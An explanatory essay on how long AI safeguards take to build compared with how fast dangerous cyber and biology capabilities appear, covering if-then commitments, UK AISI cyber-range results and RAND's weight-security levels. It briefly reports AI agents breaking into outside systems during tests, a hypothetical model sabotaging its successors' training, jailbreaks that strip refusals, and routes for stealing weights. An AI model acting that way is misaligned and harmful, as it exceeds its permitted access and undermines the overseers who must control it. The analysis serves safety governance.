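# Lead times for AI safeguards and the speed at which dangerous capabilities appear

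## The timing problem in outline

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each generation is better at biology, programming and long independent tasks. Many of these skills can be used for good or harm. A model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help a terrorist find a new toxin. Developers and governments therefore plan safeguards, which here means any measures that lower the chance of harm from a model, such as security against theft, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and teams that handle incidents.

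The timing problem arises because some safeguards take months or years to build, while a dangerous ability can appear within one generation of models, or late in the training of a single model. A developer who starts work on a safeguard only after finding the ability may finish too late, but one who starts on a suspicion may spend money on a threat that never comes.

### How developers make a model, and when harm becomes possible

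Work on a frontier model begins with pre-training, in which a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's controls. The model can therefore be stolen as soon as the developer saves a first copy of the weights, long before any customer sees a product. Whether a theft at this stage matters depends on what the partly trained model can already do and what the thief could add by training it further.

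In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the same network on a smaller, more targeted set of material so that it follows instructions, uses tools such as a web browser, works through long problems and declines harmful requests. This stage can bring out a dangerous skill that earlier tests missed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists further training, better prompts and supporting software among the things that can substantially raise a model's abilities. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do. Gains continue after release, and Anthropic's 2025 rules treated six months of accumulated improvements in technique as sufficient reason to reassess an old model.

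Post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but this protects very little once the weights are outside the developer's control. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first company policies of this kind, made this point in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He cited researchers who had cheaply removed the refusals from Meta's openly released Llama 2.

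The next stage is internal use, when employees work with the model on code, experiments and the training of its successor before the public gets it. An employee could misuse it through internal tools that lack the public product's filters. The model could also do damage on its own if training had given it aims that its makers did not intend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, places most of the near-term danger of sabotage inside AI companies, where a widely used model would have the opportunity to tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety.

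External release comes last. Customers can then reach the model through a website or programming interface, which makes misuse by strangers possible. Some will try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), calls this route the front door and theft of the weights the back door. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes theft unnecessary.

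The order of these stages decides when each safeguard has to work. Among the policies METR collected, the one from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, states the rule most plainly. G42 restricts a model's release if it lacks the necessary protection against misuse, and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if it lacks the necessary security. Withholding a model keeps customers from using it but does not stop anyone from stealing it. OpenAI's requirements depend on how severe the capability is. A model at its "High" level must have security controls during development and misuse safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI ever means to release it.

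### If-then commitments

These rules are all if-then commitments. Karnofsky gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment primer: once a model can do X, its developer must have protections Y working, and must delay release or further development until they are ready. X is a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire".

People care about harm, but the rule is tied to capability because capability is easier to test for than risk is to estimate, and it tracks danger better than computing power does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares all three measures. A limit on risk itself would be ideal, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. The computing power used in training is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it tracks danger very loosely. The paper recommends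 computing power as an early filter and capability as the key trigger for safeguards.

Karnofsky works through an example in which the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model, or even keep it.

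To find out whether a model is near such a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would compare how many weapons novices make with a laboratory and the model against how many a control group makes with the laboratory alone. Instead, researchers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, which is slow and expensive, or put written questions to the model, which was the usual method in 2024. The questions are designed to be easier than the real job, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a competent adviser on weapons. A model that does well might or might not be one, so a good score mostly removes the reassurance that a bad score would give.

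This is why Karnofsky suggests a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold, so that the "then" part of the commitment starts when tests show that the model is near the threshold instead of clearly past it. How much time this adds depends on how quickly new models' capabilities move through the margin.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published company policies of this general type. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions for halting development. Painter says such a policy becomes, in practice, a roadmap of the safety and security measures a firm must have ready by the time each dangerous capability arrives. He also thinks it changes how company leaders see security. They tend to regard the teams that advance capabilities as essential to the business and the security team as nice to have. Once they have written down that a missing safeguard stops the next model,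 security could become "the rate-limiting step", and they hire for it.

Both men recommend the format partly because it lets people who disagree about the speed of AI progress sign the same document. Those who expect dangerous models soon get their safeguards, and those who expect them late or never pay for little beyond the testing. This works well as long as Y is quick to build. If Y takes two years, the developer must either stop and wait after finding X or start building before X appears. Starting early means spending substantial money on safeguards that the sceptics don't expect to need soon, if ever, which brings back the disagreement the format had set aside.

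### Lead time, warning time and the unprotected period

Lead time is the time from deciding to build a safeguard until it works at the required strength. Warning time is the time from the event that triggers preparation until the dangerous capability exists. The unprotected period is the time when the capability exists but its safeguard does not. It equals the lead time minus the warning time, or zero if the warning time is longer.

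Suppose parents want a gate at the top of the stairs before their baby can crawl, and ordering, delivery and fitting take three weeks. If they order on the day the baby first crawls, the stairs are unprotected for three weeks. If they order when the baby starts rocking on hands and knees, and crawling follows ten days later, the stairs are unprotected for eleven days. If they order a month before the baby crawls, the gate is ready in time, though they may move house before they need it. Parents who order late can keep the door to the landing shut until the gate is fitted, but this works only as long as everyone remembers to do it.

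An AI system may also have a dangerous capability before anyone knows it, because confirming a capability is slow. The warning time is then negative, and the unprotected period is longer than the whole lead time. Anthropic switched on ASL-3, its first set of strengthened security and misuse protections, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a well-funded controlled trial, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written by an Anthropic employee, reported that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that required such evidence would not yet have triggered the protections.

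The same episode gives a rough idea of a lead time. Anthropic outlined the ASL-3 standard in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. In October 2024, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), its teams were still "developing and building" the misuse protections, while many of the security measures were already in place. The misuse protections were therefore under construction for at least seven months before their first use, which came twenty months after the first public outline.

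The danger of an unprotected period depends on which safeguard is missing. If it is a filter on customers' requests, the developer can keep the model in-house, so that only its own staff could misuse it. That doesn't solve the problem if the missing safeguard is security, because the weights are exposed to theft from the day they exist.

### The argument for starting early

The argument under examination runs as follows.

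1. Some safeguards take longer to build than the warning that a confirmed capability gives.
2. Severe harm is possible after the capability arrives and before the safeguard works.
3. Nothing else that developers or governments will actually do in that interval lowers the risk enough.
4. So the obligation to build those safeguards must start earlier, at some event that comes before anyone has confirmed the capability.

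The evidence for long lead times is strongest for security against the intelligence services of capable states. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach, within about two years, the capabilities for which the company's earlier policy seemed to require such security. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. His account calls for some caution, since he was defending a policy change that freed his employer from the requirement, but he had also promoted the requirement in 2023 and takes the blame for it. He considers protection against jailbreaks an ambitious target that proved achievable, so the argument about long lead times applies only to some safeguards.

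Harm is possible in the interval because people can steal a model or misuse it internally before its release. It is much less clear how likely that harm is. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people would want to misuse it, what means they have, and how well society has prepared.

The claim that nothing else fills the gap is the most open to dispute, because stopgaps exist. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the company could block answers in a dangerous field, substitute a less capable model, or move the weights to an isolated network. If those steps were not enough, it would withdraw the model, delete any weights it could not secure, and train no equally capable model until its security was ready. A developer that did this would lose time and money, but the public would face little extra danger, so an obligation that began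 when a capability was confirmed would come early enough.

Developers may be unwilling to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to do so, on the grounds that a company that stops alone lets competitors with weaker protections set the pace. Its current policy recommends that the whole industry secure itself against well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, but no longer promises that Anthropic will do so. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund thought a pause had been unlikely even under the old policy, which had an escape clause if competitors did not match it. A year earlier, Painter had called it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else was crossing them. Whether delay can fill the gap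 therefore depends largely on competition and politics, and the argument for early obligations gets stronger the less one trusts companies to stop.

The argument also omits a premise it needs, which is that the harm prevented by starting obligations earlier outweighs the burden of doing so. Without that premise, the conclusion that obligations must start earlier doesn't follow, even if the other three hold.

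### The worry about starting early

The opposing worry is that early obligations waste money and erode trust over threats that may not come. The expense is easiest to see in small firms. Painter mentions companies at the frontier of AI research with fewer than thirty employees, and says one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean taking the entire team off its research.

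Large firms face other problems. Karnofsky argues that very burdensome demands with modest benefits fall on the employees who care most about safety and pull them away from more important work. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He suspects that something like this happened at Anthropic, where the drive to protect model weights may have taken effort away from routine security maintenance. If he is right, an early obligation can make a company less safe even when the threat is real, because it requires the wrong safeguard.

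Trust is harder to measure. Karnofsky thinks a company that slowed down alone while the evidence was still ambiguous would mostly look as if it were "crying wolf". People would then take the next warning less seriously, which might be the one that matters.

The deeper difficulty is predicting the risks, as proponents of if-then commitments admit. Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the most important risks may not be the ones under study today. Koessler and colleagues add that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Setting triggers earlier makes both problems worse because there is less evidence to base them on. Karnofsky's answer is that many threats call for the same protections, above all strong security for model weights, so a developer can be wrong about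 the threat and still have built something useful. This is a good argument for moderate security, which also keeps out ordinary criminals, but a weaker one for extreme and expensive security, which is worth the money only if a capable state tries to steal the model.

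## How fast dangerous capabilities rise

Researchers have measured the rise of dangerous capabilities best for cyberattacks, where they can build a fake company network, let a model attack it and count how often the model gets in. Nobody can safely do the same with a pathogen, so there is less data for biology, although one of the shortest intervals on record comes from that field.

### From one model to the next

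On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged sufficiently far below its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, 87 days later, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's misuse protections took at least seven months to build. If it had started on them only after the 3.7 Sonnet results, Opus 4 would have been unprotected for about four months at best.

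Sonnet was the middle size in Anthropic's range and Opus the largest, so part of the difference between them came from scale and would have existed even if both had been released on the same day. The 87 days measure only how quickly Anthropic became unable to argue that the risk was low, since nobody had yet shown that it was high.

OpenAI's models have passed two thresholds in cyber. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. In November 2025 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It also rated the later GPT-5.2-Codex below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex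 System Card* (2026). The forecast was correct and gave less than three months' notice.

The next level, Critical, is much more demanding. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks on them without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, it could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI was already using Astra internally, and it paused the internal work that did not meet its new security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra the first Critical model.

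The first Critical model came 208 days, or just under seven months, after the first High one. Six months is a fairer figure, because in February OpenAI said it could not rule out High, and on 7 August it said the same of Critical for Astra. Both intervals are measured between announcements, and the weights existed earlier in each case.

OpenAI based its September verdict partly on Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and in the process found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about. In separate tests with human experts, Astra broke out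 of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

A company that grades its own models may have reasons to play a danger up or down, so an outside measurement helps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security risks, compares the same two models on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the easy challenges and Astra on 63 percent. The rate rose from 15 to 30 percent on the medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. These results confirm a large jump from one OpenAI model to the next, though neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

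In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessors on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Every model in the comparison scored below the median expert on one such test and above the median expert on another, about virology. These models were built for coding, so their scores may be a poor guide to what a model trained for science could do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. That figure measures how much models help at one point in time, so it can't show how fast the help is growing.

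### Trends across many models

The interval between two releases depends partly on when a company chose to publish, so a trend over many models is steadier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before release, keeps a suite of cyber tasks, such as taking a program apart to find its weaknesses. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need. These times come from timing experts on over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, for which AISI mostly uses 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

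In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, added two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

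Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's tests on software engineering, a broader skill, and got 4.2 months. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both organisations use human working time as their measure, and any flaw in that measure would affect both estimates.

A doubling time converts directly into warning time. If a model's horizon is H, the dangerous horizon is H* and the horizon doubles every T months, the time left is

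T × log₂(H* / H) months.

A safety buffer that starts preparation when models reach one-eighth of the dangerous horizon leaves three doublings to prepare. If the horizon doubles every eight months, that gives 24 months of warning, just enough for a safeguard that takes two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the warning is about 14 months and the safeguard arrives ten months late. To get 24 months of warning at the faster rate, the developer would have to start at about one thirty-fourth of the dangerous horizon, when the model still looks harmless and the spending is hard to justify. A firm that had planned around AISI's November estimate would have learned three months later that its buffer was too short.

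Later models improved faster than even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take 23 months. Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its day and six tasks are very few. AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

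Mythos Preview's results are also too high for the suite to measure reliably. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't show whether a model that solves every task could manage 20 hours or 200. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The tasks also test separate skills on self-contained targets, which leaves out much of a real attack.

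AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first scouting to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI made the hardest range, Zero Energy, public in December.

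| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
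| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak paths planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two models did so the first time AISI used it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI tested the newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50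 in computing.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of this result. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and ran entirely on its owner's premises, which is unusual today.

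Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

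Passing or failing one network doesn't give a doubling time, so the December result can't show whether the pace is now faster than one doubling every 4.7 months. It does show another jump after the one in spring. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. That is a modest claim, because AISI's older tests had already reached their limits and its new one has produced only zeros and full marks.

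Capabilities also spread after they first appear. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and Haigh concluded that abilities like Astra's would probably be available in open models during 2027. No one can recall a model's weights once they are public. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Four to six months is a short time for an organisation that still has to replace old systems.

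### Gains within one model

A model's abilities keep growing after pre-training, but a trend line shows each model as a single point. Part of the growth comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that successful approaches become more likely. Cyber tasks suit this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Much programming can also be checked automatically, and skill at finding bugs carries over to exploiting them.

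Developers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. They can give it more tools, such as a command line for running its own programs. They can write scaffolding, which is software that breaks a long job into parts, stores notes and feeds results back to the model. They can also let the model reason for longer before it answers or acts. Training and scaffolding can work together. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compress its record of a job when the record grew too long, so that it could keep working coherently over millions of tokens. A long attack requires the same kind of persistence as a long programming job.

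In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three co-authors tried to measure such gains on one scale. They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that a technique helped as much as making the training run five times larger. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the further training involved typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run. They relied on published benchmark results rather than their own experiments, and a technique that helps greatly on one benchmark may do little on another. Their survey also predates the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024.

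Since then AISI has measured the effect of longer reasoning more directly, by raising the token budget. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried and forty times the limit in the time-horizon tests. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that smaller limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit. Recent models gain more from a bigger budget than older ones do. Ordinary criminals can also afford such budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168.

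A model's test results can change substantially without a change in its name. AISI first tested a checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in its training, that finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It later received a newer checkpoint that finished 6 of 10, and reported both results within about two months of the model's announcement. More reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation, but AISI gave no cause beyond the newer checkpoint.

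The difference could also be partly luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still appear in 37 percent of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower results make chance less likely, since the older checkpoint never finished that test and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs. AISI concluded that testing later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. A developer that tests only at the start of post-training could therefore release, or leave exposed to theft, a model noticeably more capable than the one it tested.

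OpenAI's Astra models also changed between versions. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, cost well under half as much to run on Zero Energy and needed a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for the older version. OpenAI has not published how much of this improvement came from further training of the same network. It treated such training as risky in itself. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI held back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had put stricter security around them.

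### Why steady progress can cross a threshold suddenly

Between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose moderately, from 16 to 22, but complete takeovers rose from none to 3 in 10 attempts. The second increase matters more because complete takeovers cause the damage.

When an attack takes many steps, a gain of a few percentage points in per-step reliability can turn it from one that almost never works into one that often does, even though the gain barely shows in an average over single steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each equally likely to succeed, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes about 3 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it completes 19 percent, and at 98 percent about half. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry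 a failed one, so the exact numbers are only illustrative, but the steep rise in completed attempts is realistic.

The rise was sharper between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's tests of single flaws, Astra's success rates were two to five times Sol's. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs.

A model can also cross a threshold suddenly when the threshold combines several tests. OpenAI required a model to pass three tests before it would consider the High rating, because its review of past severe incidents had found that each needed three skills: finding serious flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, yet it only matched its predecessor on competition-style hacking problems, and it scored 90 percent, up from 87, on the web-application test that OpenAI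 uses for consistency. That three-point gain may have helped move the model into the High category, which has quite different safeguards. OpenAI cautions that passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for High capability itself, since none of them includes a defended target.

Capabilities rise in steps because developers release models months apart, which leaves no models to test at the levels in between. With a 4.7-month doubling time, if a developer finishes a major model every nine or ten months, each one has about four times the time horizon of the last. A safety buffer narrower than that can fall entirely between two consecutive models, so that the first model to pass the lower edge of the buffer is already past the threshold.

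### Tests that understate a model

All these measurements assume that the test brought out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Tests usually under-elicit a model because they allow too few tokens, use crude scaffolding, lack tools, or meet refusals. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse than other models because it had declined to answer, or had given a deliberately limited reply, on 30 percent of the questions. OpenAI now counts such replies as correct when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that they aren't mistaken for a lack of ability.

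The same formula gives the warning time lost to under-elicitation. A test that measures only half of a model's true horizon detects each level one doubling late, which is 4.7 months at the February 2026 rate. A test that measures only one-eighth is three doublings late, which uses up the entire buffer in the earlier example. The developer would then record the model as just entering the buffer on the day it reached the dangerous level.

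AISI accepts that its time horizon estimates are somewhat too low, because keeping the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold lets it compare old models with new ones. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so the limit probably hides more of their ability each year, and the true doubling time may be shorter than the measured one. The measured doubling time would be right if the limit and scaffold lowered every model's horizon by the same proportion.

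The success rate at which a model's time horizon is measured can also delay an alarm. A horizon at 80 percent success helps a company judge when it could trust a model with a job, but an attacker may need only one success. A model that finishes an attack 3 times in 10 has about an 83 percent chance of finishing at least one of five independent attempts, if nobody notices the failures and shuts the attacker out. This is one reason OpenAI scores its hacking problems by whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries.

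Tests can also overstate what models can do. The flaws in a benchmark may have been in the training data, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench, and an undefended network is easier to attack than a real one. The router mistake in Zero Energy helped the models. AISI still calls its Zero Energy results a floor, because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on them, and it did not try to measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

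## Building security for model weights

Security for model weights must work from the first saved copy, earlier than other safeguards, and it takes the longest to build. A company can cut the number of accounts with access to the weights within weeks, but to withstand a major state's intelligence service it may need buildings and chips that don't exist yet.

### Levels of security and the attackers they should stop

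The usual measure of security for model weights is a five-level scale that RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level describes the kind of attacker a system could probably stop, and includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an attack |
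|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | Using a known flaw in software that its owner never updated |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An employee copying the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Using a stock of software flaws that no one else has found |
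| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Tampering with equipment before the developer receives it |

RAND lists 38 attack routes for stealing model weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them on real targets. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Some routes that sound exotic are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

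Experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed the countermeasure for a route at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates but higher for states. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may therefore have no protection against those eight.

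Strong security on one route to the weights does not make up for weak security on another. A company can guard its main servers perfectly and still lose the weights from a forgotten copy on an old machine. Because any single defence may fail without its owner noticing, RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before spending money on the next, since cost and effort rise steeply. It makes an exception for a company that has to climb several levels within a few years. RAND advises such a company to identify the higher-level measures that can't be rushed and start on them while it completes the lower levels.

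In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. No one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products then on sale. Some of the necessary work might take years, and a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to finish all of it. RAND's list of measures was fairly optimistic, because it left out any that required new research.

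The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. The argument for starting early depends on both groups being wrong, because the slow work is unnecessary if SL3 is enough, and an early start gives no real protection if nothing is enough. In the second case, the only safe course is not to have the dangerous weights at all.

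### Changes that take weeks

A security build contains hundreds of tasks, but how long it takes depends mostly on the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another. Changes to policy and access are the quickest, because the company doesn't need anyone's permission or have to build anything.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. It described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company was by then blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, retiring old services, tightening identity checks, and reducing the number of human and automated accounts with access to the weights. It was also temporarily assigning 150 product engineers to security.

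Fifteen months after declaring its ASL-3 protections active, Anthropic still had surplus accounts and outdated services to remove, even though it had already been through a large security build. New ones accumulate whenever people are busy with other work, so even the quick measures need constant upkeep. The backlog also fits Karnofsky's suspicion that the drive to protect the weights had drawn effort away from routine maintenance.

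Before the longer engineering work can do much good, a company has to find all its copies of the weights and move them onto a few monitored systems. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. This is hard because researchers copy weights to work on them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force on defences against states, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

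### Engineering that takes months

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the best-documented effort to build security for model weights, which included more than 100 new controls. Some of these required engineering as well as changes in policy.

Under two-party approval, an employee who wants access to the weights has to identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's consent. The permission is temporary. A thief who takes over one employee's account can't get the weights with that account alone. The system does little to protect the weights while uncontrolled copies exist elsewhere, so collecting those copies comes first.

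Allowlisting lets company computers run only approved programs, which stops much malicious software. The security team first has to learn which programs employees legitimately use, or allowlisting will also block programs they need for their work.

Limiting the rate of outbound data makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, while a text answer to a customer takes up very little space. At one gigabit per second, a thief inside the network could send out two terabytes in about four and a half hours, possibly before anyone noticed. At ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take eighteen and a half days, giving the security team a good chance of spotting it and cutting the connection.

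Setting such a limit requires a map of all the data that normally leaves the network, because a limit below the normal flow would block ordinary work. Anthropic found that drawing this map also improved its ability to detect intruders. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. In May 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and experimental, and expected them to become tight enough only over time.

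Anthropic took up to twenty months to build the controls, counting from its first public outline of ASL-3. Some of them may date back further, since Anthropic had written about two-party approval two months before that outline. It decided to have the full set ready for its next top model only after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than three months before the controls were needed for Opus 4. A company starting from nothing at that point could hardly have finished in time.

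Hiring probably took much of the time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, reports that in 2022 the team was two people working part-time. By the time of the talk it had a few dozen. When Anthropic activated the standard, 5.2 percent of its staff worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that the standard had anticipated.

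After activation, Anthropic still had to close exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Lead times for security are often hard to measure because a security programme is never completely finished. Unlike a classifier or a gate, it has no single day on which it starts working, and the company itself decides when it has met the standard.

The standard also leaves out the most capable attackers. It covers hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as state programmes that attack broadly without singling out Anthropic. It does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, or the roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

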